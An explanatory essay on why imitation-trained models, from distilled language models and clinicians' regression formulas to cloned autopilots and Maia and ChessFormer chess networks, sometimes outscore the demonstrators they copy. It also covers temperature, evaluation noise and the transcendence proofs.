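# When an imitator scores higher than the model it was trained to imitate

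## What it means to beat a demonstrator

Imitation training builds a model by having it reproduce the outputs of a demonstrator, which can be a person or another model. The copy is usually somewhat worse than the original, but not always. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter language model that averaged 76.11% on six mathematics tests, while the 30-billion-parameter teacher that guided it averaged 73.82%. The training method differs from plain copying, which left the same student at 65.74%, but it doesn't reward correct answers, so such a reward can't explain the student's lead over its teacher.

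The puzzle is older than language models. It also matters for safety because some arguments that a model is safe rely on its being a copy of something people already trust.

### How a model learns to copy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results, so that they add up to 1. The model draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

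Imitation training adjusts the model to give high probability to whatever the demonstrator produced next. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the demonstrator's actual output, averaged over the training examples. The loss on a single example is 0.11 if the model gave that output a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%.

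The loss doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, so it pushes the student to copy the demonstrator's habits, including its mistakes. Suppose a demonstrator answers a certain question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. The student's average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when it gives A and B at those same rates. A student that answers A 99% of the time has an average loss of 1.39, even if A is the right answer.

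When the demonstrator is a model, engineers call the procedure distillation, the demonstrator the teacher, and the imitator the student. In the simplest version, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on the text. If the developer has access to the teacher's probabilities, the student can train on those instead, which hold more information. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph that a teacher rates 72% cat, 20% fox, 6% dog and 2% rabbit. The label "cat" alone would omit that this cat looks rather like a fox. In a newer version, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the developer uses the teacher's probabilities to grade each token. The 8-billion-parameter student above learned by a variant of this. In self-distillation, the student has the same design and size as the teacher,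 or starts as a copy of it.

Temperature is a number that divides the scores before the softmax step. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the photograph, the model's probabilities become 92% cat and 7% fox at 0.5, and 50% cat and 27% fox at 2. Near zero, the model always picks its most probable option, which is called greedy decoding. Developers use a high temperature to soften the teacher's probabilities during training, and choose a temperature again when the finished model answers questions.

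Changing the sampling temperature can change a model's score without any training. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a true/false test on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly across questions between one third and 1. At temperature 1, its expected score is 67%. At temperature 0, it correctly answers every question where that chance was above one half. These are three quarters of the questions, so it scores 75%. If a student and teacher ran at different temperatures, that difference alone may explain the gap between their scores.

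The 76.11% is a pass@1 score, the share of questions a model gets right in a single attempt. Single attempts vary, so Fang, Zhong and colleagues drew 16 answers per question at temperature 0.7 and averaged the scores. The related measure pass@k counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is right.

### Why an exact copy cannot win

Imagine that the training worked perfectly, so that on every question the student gives every possible answer exactly the probability the teacher gives it. A model's expected score is just the score of each answer weighted by its probability, so the two expected scores are identical. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, draw the blunt consequence for image classifiers: a student that outperforms its teacher has failed at distillation. The argument carries over to anything with a score. (Truly exact copies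 hardly exist in practice. As *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out, a change of graphics chip or of low-level arithmetic can noticeably alter the outputs of the very same model.)

A student that scores higher than its teacher must therefore differ from it somewhere, and one can calculate the minimum difference. Total variation distance measures this as the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same output. It equals the sum of the excess probabilities for all the answers that the student gives more often than the teacher.

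Now write P(y) for the teacher's probability of giving answer y to some question, Q(y) for the student's, and s(y) for the score of that answer, between 0 and 1. The student's expected lead on the question is

Σ [Q(y) − P(y)] · s(y), summed over all answers y.

Where the student gives an answer more often than the teacher, the term is at most Q(y) − P(y), because s(y) never exceeds 1. Where the student gives it less often, the term is zero or negative, because s(y) never falls below 0. So the lead cannot exceed the sum of the excesses, which is the total variation distance. Averaging over all the questions on a test gives

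score gap ≤ average total variation distance.

The same steps with P and Q swapped limit how far the student can fall behind. Scores on another scale require multiplying the distance by the width of the scale. *The Likelihood Encoder for Lossy Compression* (2014) states this general form of the inequality. For a judge (a person or model that rates answers by preference) who gives marks from 1 to 10, the factor is 9.

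If a student scores 76% and its teacher scores 74%, the average distance between their answer distributions must be at least 0.02. Two distributions at that distance can still give the same answer 98 times in 100, so a student can copy its teacher very closely and still lead by two points, provided that nearly all the differences are improvements. That would be surprising if the differences were just copying errors, because random changes to the answers of a teacher that is already right 74% of the time should mostly do harm.

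A student's score can differ from the demonstrator's by the full distance between their answer distributions. Suppose a demonstrator answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and a student learns those probabilities exactly but runs at temperature zero. The student always answers A, so the distance is 0.3. The student scores 0.3 higher than the demonstrator if A is right and 0.3 lower if B is right.

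The distance in the inequality is between whole answers, and it can be large even when the distances between next-token probabilities are small. *TV-Regulated OPD* (Xiao, Niu et al., 2026) sensibly uses the average per-token distance to regulate the strength of distillation, but that average does not cap the score gap. If a student gives, at each step, a probability of 0.001 to some token that the teacher would never write, 63% of its 1,000-token answers will contain at least one such token.

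The inequality also gives only a minimum for how much two models differ, so models with equal scores can still differ widely. Two models that each score 70% may get the same questions right, or they may both be right on only 40% of the questions and disagree on the other 60%. Milder versions of this are common. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that when models were compressed by storing their numbers at lower precision, about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words in front of exam questions. Grok 4.20's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a large test, rose by 0.1 points, but its accuracy changed by an average of 5.4 points per question and fell by 21.4 points on the worst-hit tenth of questions.

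Fidelity, meaning how often or how closely the student's outputs agree with the teacher's on the same inputs, must be measured separately from performance. Across distilled language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between the two. Raw agreement is an imperfect measure of fidelity. Stanton and colleagues observe that a model that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 75% of the time must agree on at least 70% of questions, even if the models are unrelated.

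### Chance

All of this concerns expected scores, which can't be observed directly. A test measures performance on a finite set of questions, so a gap between two test scores may just be luck.

If a model's accuracy is a and the test has n independent questions, the standard error of its score, roughly the typical error due to luck, is √(a(1 − a)/n). For 30 questions at 75%, this is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 30) = 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 60% to 90%. If two models answer separate sets of questions, their squared standard errors add, so the standard error of the difference between their scores is 11.2 points. A two-point lead on such a test is therefore very little evidence that one model is better. Each model would have to answer about 3,600 questions for a two-point gap at this level to be statistically significant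 by the conventional threshold. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library, similarly warns that gaps of this size are frequently within the noise on tests of a few thousand items.

The AIME, an American mathematics competition that developers routinely use to compare reasoning models, has only 30 questions a year, so each question is worth 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds each on the AIME and two other mathematics tests, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that one distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored from 18.3% to 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, depending on the seed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that the formula usually understates the uncertainty when a test has fewer than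 a few hundred questions.

There are two easy ways to reduce this uncertainty. One is to sample many answers per question, which averages out the randomness in each answer but not the variation due to which questions are on the test. In an example where difficulty varies evenly, Miller calculates that resampling can remove at most two thirds of the variance. The other is to give both models the same questions and analyse the differences question by question. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference in the 30-question example drops from 11.2 points to 7.9. A faithful student's scores should correlate more strongly than that with its teacher's, so the paired comparison should help even more here.

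Chance inflates a score much more when the model was chosen for scoring well. Training produces a series of saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and developers often report the one that scored best, which is partly a matter of luck. For the best of K measured candidates, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives an average overstatement of (1 − h²) · σ · κ, plus any error common to all the candidates. σ is the spread of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is how far the best of K candidates stands above their average, in units of that spread. With ten equally good candidates, h² is zero and κ is about 1.54, so on the 30-question test the winner would look 12 points better than it is. Checkpoints from a single training run give many of the same answers, which reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate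 it. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) picked the best checkpoint from each of 75 training runs using half of the test questions. The chosen checkpoints beat the final ones by an average of 1.33 points on that half and 0.05 points on the other.

Larger tests reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, is about 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Choosing among tests has the same effect as choosing among checkpoints. If a developer compares an equally good student and teacher on six separate tests, the student will score higher on at least one about 98% of the time.

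### The other explanations

A gap that remains after these checks can still come from the scoring, even if the student has no intent to exploit it. Length and style effects arise when a judge scores an answer higher for its form, such as its length or formatting, though its content is no better. Evaluator exploitation covers gains from other flaws in the scoring, such as test questions that leaked into the student's training data or a model judge that is biased towards models related to it.

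Denoising is improvement from removing random variation in the demonstrator's outputs. The simplest case is the greedy student that always answered A. Denoising only helps where the demonstrator is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. Distillation can have a similar effect even if the temperature is unchanged. In *Beyond Single Tokens* (2026), distilled image and text generators tend to outperform their teachers considerably. The paper suggests this is because ordinary training makes a teacher spread its probability widely, while distillation concentrates it on the more likely outputs.

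Regularization differs from averaging out random mistakes because the errors come from the teacher's training data. The teacher has fitted that data too closely, including its accidents and errors, and the student improves because something in its training holds it to simpler functions that leave those patterns out. For example, a teacher network that has memorised a photograph of a fox mislabelled as "cat" will answer "cat" every time, so taking the majority of a hundred answers gains nothing. A majority vote would correct the mistakes of a demonstrator who knows foxes well but slips at random.

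Pooling requires more than one demonstrator. If one knows chemistry and another knows history, a student trained on both can learn to answer questions in both subjects and score higher than either demonstrator.

A student may also have knowledge from before the imitation began, and the training may merely make that knowledge easier to use. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), distillation raised every student's average single-attempt score, but on every test that score stayed at or below the share of problems the same student could solve within 32 or 48 attempts before distillation. Those students still scored below their teacher, but a student that starts out knowing more might match or beat it.

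The last candidate is an outside signal, meaning information about correct answers that doesn't come from the teacher. The signal is explicit in *Dr. OPD* (2026), which uses a reward for correct results to decide which parts of the teacher's feedback a student should follow more closely. One student the same size as the teacher then beat it on all five tests. The signal is easier to miss when a developer has the teacher write thousands of solutions, checks them against an answer key and throws away the wrong ones. The teacher wrote every example the student sees, but the student is in effect imitating a demonstrator that never gets the final answer wrong.

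## Formulas fitted to clinicians and controllers copied from pilots

An imitator can be as simple as a weighted sum. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, fitted such formulas to the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists without using the patients' actual diagnoses, and most of the formulas predicted those diagnoses better than the psychologists they copied. Twenty years later, computer scientists saw a similar result when they copied the control movements of pilots and crane operators.

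### Twenty-nine clinicians and their formulas

The 861 patients came from seven American hospitals and clinics, which had diagnosed each of them as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. All had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that yields 11 scores, each measuring how closely a patient's answers resemble those of people with a particular disorder. The psychologist Paul Meehl had asked the 29 clinicians to use these scores to rate every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The task should have been hard for a weighted sum, because clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on the pattern the scores formed together.

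For each clinician, Goldberg used linear regression to find the formula, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, that came closest to that clinician's ratings. He then measured the validity of each clinician and each formula, meaning the correlation between their ratings and the actual diagnoses. A validity of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The typical clinician's validity was 0.28 and the typical formula's was 0.31.

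A regression formula gives each patient a single number, which estimates the average rating the clinician would give to someone with those scores, whereas a language model learns the demonstrator's whole mix of answers. If a clinician would rate the same profile 6 on one day and 8 on another, the formula gives it about 7 every time. It resembles a student running at temperature zero in that it always gives the same answer to the same input.

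Goldberg's core explanation is that the formula removes random variation from the clinician's ratings. A clinician "has his days", he writes, and boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction add variation that can only lower the ratings' validity.

Of the 29 formulas, 25 (86%) beat their clinician. The largest gain in validity was 0.07 and the largest loss was 0.01. Goldberg also fitted the formulas to some of the patients and compared them with the clinicians on the rest. The formulas still beat the clinicians 86% of the time when fitted to half of the patients, and 72% of the time when fitted to a tenth, which is only 86 patients for 11 weights.

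The evidence is weaker than 25 wins out of 29 might suggest. All the clinicians rated the same patients, so the 29 comparisons aren't independent, but the significance test treats them as if they were. The typical formula led in five of the seven groups of patients, by as much as 0.104, but trailed by 0.067 in another. Goldberg marks only three of the groups as "uncontaminated", which in research on psychological tests usually means that the people making the diagnosis hadn't seen the test scores. In those three groups, the formula trailed by about 0.02 on average. They contain only 300 patients in total, too few to distinguish that result from a lead of 0.03, so we can't tell from this study alone how large the gain is, or even whether it would appear in a cleaner test.

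### The lens model equation

Goldberg used an identity called the lens model equation to work out when a formula should beat the person it copies. Hammond, Hursch and Todd had introduced it in 1964, and Tucker had put it in this form:

ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

Here ra is the clinician's validity. The other terms, with their values in the study, are as follows.

| Term | What it measures | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings |
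|---|---|---|---|
| Re | How well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnoses | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rs | How well a weighted sum of the scores predicts the clinician's ratings | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| G | The correlation between the outputs of those two weighted sums | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| C | The correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained in the diagnoses and in the ratings | 0.08 | 0.13 |

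The product G·Re·Rs is the validity a clinician gets from weighting the scores sensibly. It shrinks when the clinician often departs from those weights, because the departures lower Rs. The product containing C is the validity of the departures. It is positive if, for example, the clinician correctly recognises an informative combination of scores that no weighted sum could capture.

A formula never departs from its own weights, so its Rs is 1. That makes the product containing C zero and leaves a validity of G·Re, which is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Subtracting the clinician's validity gives the formula's lead:

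Δ = G·Re·(1 − Rs) − C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

For the typical clinician, the formula's lead is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 − 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.072 − 0.046 = 0.026. (The study gives 0.028 because it averaged over the clinicians before rounding.) The formula gained 0.072 by being consistent and lost 0.046 because some of the clinicians' departures from it were right. If C had been about 0.13 instead of 0.08, the formula would have had no lead.

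The equation is consistent with the argument that an exact copy can't score higher than the original. As Rs approaches 1, the formula reproduces the clinician's ratings more closely and Δ approaches zero.

A low Rs reflects everything in the ratings that a weighted sum can't reproduce. That includes random variation, but it could also include a rule based on combinations of scores that the clinician applies consistently. Goldberg's analysis doesn't separate the two, but he cites ten years of research in which such formulas predicted people's judgments about as well as those people's own repeated judgments did. This suggests that most of what the formulas miss is random.

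He could also test the denoising explanation. If the formulas beat the clinicians by removing random variation, they should gain little when something else has already removed it. Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians does this, since their individual slips largely cancel out. The averaged ratings had a validity of 0.35, and a formula fitted to them had a validity of 0.33. The equation shows why: Δ is now 0.72 × 0.46 × 0.11 − 0.13 × 0.89 × 0.45 = 0.036 − 0.052 = −0.016. The gain from consistency halved, while the loss grew slightly because the slips no longer obscured the clinicians' valid departures from the formula as much.

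Pooling has a small effect in the same figures. The formula fitted to the averaged ratings has a validity of 0.33, against 0.31 for the typical formula. It is as valid as the average of the 29 separate formulas' outputs. Those formulas have no random variation left to remove, so the gain comes from combining 29 different sets of weights.

Neither averaging nor modelling can correct a mistake that all the clinicians share. Cronbach and Gleser had warned in 1965 that if everyone misjudges how much a piece of information matters, the formula will weight it wrongly too. The gap between 0.31 and the 0.46 that the best weighted sum achieved measures how much accuracy is lost by using the typical clinician's weights. One clinician's formula reached 0.43, but that clinician was only the third most accurate of the 29, and Goldberg found no reliable way to pick the best formula without knowing the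 diagnoses.

### Random weights

Psychologists use the term "judgmental bootstrapping" for replacing a person with a formula fitted to that person's judgments. It is unrelated to the statistical method called bootstrapping. The psychologist Robyn Dawes at first explained its success much as Goldberg did. In 1971 he wrote that people follow valid principles but follow them poorly, and that the formula extracts the principles. He wrote "I was wrong" a year later, after quoting this explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972).

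Dawes changed his mind after making a comparison that nobody had made before. Any formula is perfectly consistent, so a formula can predict better than the person it was fitted to without showing that the person's weights are worth anything. Testing the weights requires comparing the person's formula with formulas whose weights come from somewhere else. Dawes had an assistant choose weights at random. The assistant put all the variables on the same scale and reversed some where necessary, so that a higher value should predict a higher outcome. He then drew a random number for each variable from a normal distribution, dropped any minus sign and used the result as the weight. He made 10,000 such formulas for each task.

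Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* gives results for five tasks, from work he published with Corrigan in 1974. The figures are validities, averaged over people or formulas where there were several.

| Task | People | Formulas fitted to people | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on true outcomes, tested on new cases | Best possible weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
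| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters had given to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

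The formulas fitted to people beat the people in all five tasks. But random weights did better than the fitted formulas in three tasks and only slightly worse in the other two. Equal weights beat both the fitted formulas and random weights in every task. In the ellipse task, the true values came from multiplying pairs of features such as size and greyness, yet adding the features predicted those values almost perfectly.

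Random weights do so well because the output of a weighted sum is not very sensitive to its weights, as long as their signs are right. Suppose one formula gives the second of two variables twice the weight of the first, and another does the opposite. If the variables are unrelated, the outputs of the two formulas still have a correlation of 0.80. If the variables have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, as test scores and school grades might, the outputs have a correlation of 0.93. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", a phrase he credits to von Winterfeldt and Edwards, meaning that almost any weights near the best ones are nearly as good. Averaging the random weights cancels their errors and gives equal weights, which therefore do better than a typical random set, just as the average of 29 clinicians' ratings beats the typical clinician's.

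The lens model equation shows where the two explanations disagree. A formula's validity is G·Re, where Re is the validity of the best possible weighted sum and G is the quality of the formula's weights. On Goldberg's data, G is about 0.67 for the clinicians' weights and 0.65 for random ones. For the faculty ratings at Oregon, it is 0.46 for the admissions committee's weights and 0.72 for random ones, so random weights would have predicted the ratings better. In both explanations, the formula wins by discarding whatever a weighted sum can't reproduce, but they differ about what is left. Goldberg took it to be the clinician's expertise in a purer form, but on these five tasks it was mostly the knowledge of which variables matter and in which direction.

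The researchers supplied that knowledge to the random formulas by choosing the variables and setting the signs. In the formulas fitted to clinicians, the signs came from the clinicians. So imitation did transmit something useful, but much less than the higher scores seemed to suggest. The rest of the gain came from restricting the imitator to a simple form, a crude counterpart to the regularization used in neural networks. In 1972 Dawes admitted he was "not quite yet willing" to abandon the idea that a formula distils an expert's essence, but by 1979 he mostly had.

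### How often the formulas win

In 1979, Dawes knew of one published exception. Libby had asked 43 bank loan officers to look at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judge which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their formulas 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own formula. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, which makes them awkward for a weighted sum. When he rescaled the ratios and fitted the formulas again, 72% of the formulas beat their officers. He made this change after seeing Libby's result, which is a reason for some caution, but it doesn't require knowing which firms failed. It does show that the winner can depend on a technical choice about the imitator's inputs. (The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80% of the firms correctly.)

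The broadest evidence comes from *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), a meta-analysis of 35 studies covering 52 tasks and 1,110 formulas. The tasks ranged from diagnosing heart disease to forecasting hail. Formulas beat people on 42 of the tasks, and their average lead in validity was 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). The formulas did worst in a study where clinicians and students estimated IQ from Rorschach inkblot tests, trailing by 0.14 to 0.19.

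The average lead was 0.03 over experts (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10), the same as in Goldberg's study, and 0.12 over novices. Novices may have more to gain because they are less consistent, but the difference could also come from the tasks, since experts and novices nearly always did different ones. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error and similar problems on a subset of 44 tasks, the overall lead rose to 0.23 and the lead over experts became larger than the lead over novices. The corrected figure is an estimate of what perfect measurements would show, not an observed lead. The direction of the effect seems well established, but its size for experts is still uncertain.

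### The clean-up effect

From 1990 onwards, computer scientists tried the same idea on physical skills. Skilled operators often can't explain how they do the job, so the researchers recorded the operators' actions and had a learning program derive control rules from the recordings. The researchers called this behavioural cloning.

*Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (Sammut, 1996) describes how Sammut and three colleagues built controllers by copying pilots in a flight simulator. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, from take-off to landing, and the simulator recorded about 90,000 control actions along with the state of the aircraft. A program called C4.5 turned each pilot's recordings into decision trees, which are nested if-then rules such as "if the nose is no more than 4 degrees above the horizon and the plane is moving, pull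 back on the stick". The team divided the flight into seven stages and built a separate tree for each of four controls in each stage.

The recordings contained many needless movements, as well as corrections pilots had to make after their attention lapsed. C4.5 prunes its trees by removing branches that rest on little data or don't improve accuracy. In *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, Bain and Sammut (2001) suggest that pruning removed the effects of these inconsistent actions, and the resulting autopilot flew very smoothly. Researchers named this the clean-up effect. Goldberg's explanation was the same, but with regression in place of pruning.

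Clones of crane operators also outperformed the people they copied. The operators had to move a load hanging from a rope and set it down without letting it swing. In a simulated telephone factory, a clone learned from 200 shifts how a human scheduler assigned workers to the production line, and then did at least as well as the scheduler on 25 new shifts. Bratko, in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, adds pole balancing, an F-16 simulator and a machining process, and reports that clones "occasionally" surpassed their originals in every domain. Neither review reports how often or by how much, so this evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the clinicians' formulas.

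It is also less clear that these clones learned only from the demonstrator. Sammut's team pruned the rules step by step, testing each version in the simulator until the rules could no longer fly the plane, and kept the smallest version that could. The rules came from the pilot's recordings, but the tests helped select them by adding outside information about which rules worked. The team also programmed the switching between stages by hand.

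One of Bratko's examples shows how little a successful clone may resemble its operator. Students learned to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. Two of them spent about a week trying to program their method, but none of their programs could do the task. A learning program then produced several working controllers from 20 seconds of one student's recorded actions. The controller that Bratko examined reversed the direction of the push about five times as often as the student did, and its movements looked more like those of a textbook controller. The textbook solution is a weighted sum of four measurements, and the clone's rules consisted of weighted sums of the same four. As with the random weights, much of the clone's success may have come from the form of the imitator.

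The clones also coped badly with a different starting position or a disturbance, and according to Bain and Sammut they could fail entirely in situations outside the range of their training data. In calm air, a pilot who has reached the right height and heading has nothing more to do, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back on course. Pruning may have made this worse, since a program that removes infrequent actions can remove rare but necessary recoveries along with needless twitches. In a later experiment described by Sammut, Arentz added random turbulence to the simulator while the pilots were flying. The pilots then had to correct their course constantly, and the clones trained on those flights could cope with varied conditions.

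## Chess models trained on weaker players

Chess is better than a flight simulator for testing imitators. Websites record millions of games between people of every level and rate each player by their results. An imitator can earn a rating the same way, so researchers can train a model only on games between players below a certain rating and measure whether it plays above that rating.

A player rated d points above an opponent should score about 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game on average, counting a draw as half a win. This is 64% for a lead of 100 points, 76% for 200 and 93% for 450. On Lichess, a free chess website that supplied most of the games discussed here, the average rating in 2020 was 1525 and only 5% of players were rated below 1000.

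### Maia

To build a program that plays like a person of a given strength, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine neural networks, together called Maia, to predict the next move in human games. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games in which both players' ratings fell in the same 100-point band, ranging from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. Maia is a greedy imitator because it always plays the move to which it gives the highest probability. Unlike ordinary chess programs, it doesn't search through possible continuations before moving.

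In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues write that every network plays above the rating band of the players it was trained to copy. They compare a game against Maia 1100 to a game against a committee of 1100-rated players, whose idiosyncratic mistakes tend to average out.

Three of the networks play on Lichess as bots, and their ratings there only partly support this claim. In May 2024, the bot trained on players rated in the 1100s was rated 1520 in bullet (the fastest of these formats), 1432 in blitz (a few minutes per player), 1513 in rapid and 1582 in classical games. In June 2024, the bot trained on 1500s was rated about 1700 in rapid and 1637 in classical. But in blitz, the bot trained on 1900s was rated well below the players it imitates, at 1591 in June 2024 and 1686 in April 2026. The gain shrinks as the imitated players get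 stronger, and it seems to become a loss for the strongest group.

That loss may not be real, because a bot's rating depends on who plays against it. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) matched each human opponent with the Maia network closest to that person's rating. Maia performed at a level of 1251 against players rated around 1100. Against players rated around 2500, who must have faced the 1900 network, it performed at 2138, some 450 points higher than that network's bot has reached in the general pool. The gain at the low end appears in both sets of figures, but it is smaller in the paper's.

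The networks also play more alike than their training bands would suggest. The Lichess blogger jk_182 gave three of them 20,552 puzzles in *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*. The networks trained on players rated in the 1100s, 1500s and 1900s solved them at the level of players rated 1411, 1434 and 1435. Puzzle ratings are a separate scale, but the networks can still be compared with each other. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that any two of the Maia networks they compared chose the same move in 65% to 79% of positions. A plausible reason is that weak and strong players often have the same favourite move and differ mainly in how often they play it, while a greedy imitator always plays it.

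### An exact copy of a crowd

Inspired mainly by the lowest Maia network, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) turned the committee idea into a theory and tested it in *Transcendence*. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model outperforms every expert who produced its training data.

Suppose there are k experts, and f_i(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives output y for input x. In chess, x is the game so far and y is the next move. For each input, one expert, chosen at random with equal chances, supplies the output. The training data then follow the average of the experts' probabilities:

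f̄(y|x) = (1/k) · Σ f_i(y|x), summed over the k experts.

Every output earns a reward, and R(f) is the average reward that f earns on the test. Transcendence means that

R(student) > max R(f_i),

so the student has to beat the best expert and not just the average one.

A student with unlimited data and perfect training would learn f̄ exactly. Since its probabilities are averages of the experts', so is its expected reward:

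R(f̄) = (1/k) · Σ R(f_i) ≤ max R(f_i).

An exact imitator of one player gets the same score as that player, and an exact imitator of a group gets the group's average score. For example, if three players would score 40%, 50% and 60% on a test, an exact imitator of the three would score 50%.

The proof assumes that each expert is equally likely to supply the output for every input. If the experts mostly answered the questions they were good at, the data would favour the better answer to each question, and a model that imitated the data exactly could outperform every expert. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues leave that case to later work.

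### Low temperature as a vote

Under these assumptions, a student can therefore outscore its teacher only by departing from an exact copy, such as by lowering the temperature. Dividing a model's scores by a temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. When τ is below 1, this increases the most probable move's lead.

Suppose that in some position players choose the best move 50% of the time and each of two blunders 25% of the time. In another position, 60% of them fall for the same blunder and 40% find the best move. An imitator that has learned these probabilities exactly will find the best move this often:

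| Temperature | Errors split between two blunders | 60% share one blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 89% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature near zero, the student's play works like a vote in which each expert divides one vote among the possible moves according to their own probabilities. The paper calls this a majority vote, but the winning move needs only the most votes, not more than half. Whether the vote helps depends on how the errors are distributed. In a game made up only of positions like these two, greedy play would find the best move more often than the players do if fewer than five ninths of the positions had a shared blunder.

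Voting can even correct players who are usually wrong. Suppose two players each choose the best move in a position 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, one always plays blunder A and the other always plays blunder B. A greedy copy of either player alone would always blunder. In the average of the two, the best move has 40% and each blunder has 30%, so a greedy copy of both always plays the best move. Voting can therefore cancel the players' different habits, as well as one player's random slips. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also titled *Transcendence*, illustrate the mechanism with a similar pair of experts.

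Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that a student beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if the fully greedy student, which always picks its most probable move, does. (Their formula applies the temperature to the probabilities instead of the scores behind them, but both versions pick the same move as the temperature approaches zero.) They then prove that the greedy student beats the best expert in two idealised cases.

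In one case, a single noisy expert plays the best move with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks any legal move at random. Even if ρ is 90% and there are 20 legal moves, the best move is still the most likely, at 14.5% compared with 4.5% for each of the others. A greedy student always picks the most likely move, so it always plays the best one, although the expert it learned from is wrong 85.5% of the time.

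In the other case, several experts complement each other. Each plays perfectly in one kind of position and at random in all the others. With five such experts and 20 legal moves, the best move always gets 24% of the vote and each of the others 4%, so the greedy student is perfect everywhere. It beats every expert provided the test includes at least two of the five kinds of position. (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, later studied experts with different knowledge in more detail.)

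Both proofs assume that a player who doesn't know the best move picks at random, so the wrong votes scatter. Real players' mistakes are more alike. Anderson and colleagues report that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time. They also show a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move that the networks predict players will stop choosing only at a rating of around 1500. A greedy copy of weaker players would make that mistake every time. The proofs therefore show that voting can work, but it would take an experiment to find out whether real players' errors scatter enough.

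### The ChessFormer experiment

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained three 50-million-parameter models, which they call ChessFormers, on games from the roughly one billion that people played on Lichess between January and October 2023. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300, and the third from players rated up to 1500.

The models learned to predict the next character in games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The text did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. It gave each game's result only after the last move, so the models could not use the result to predict moves. The models also had no earlier training. These conditions rule out the most obvious ways the models could have gained knowledge of good moves from a source other than the games.

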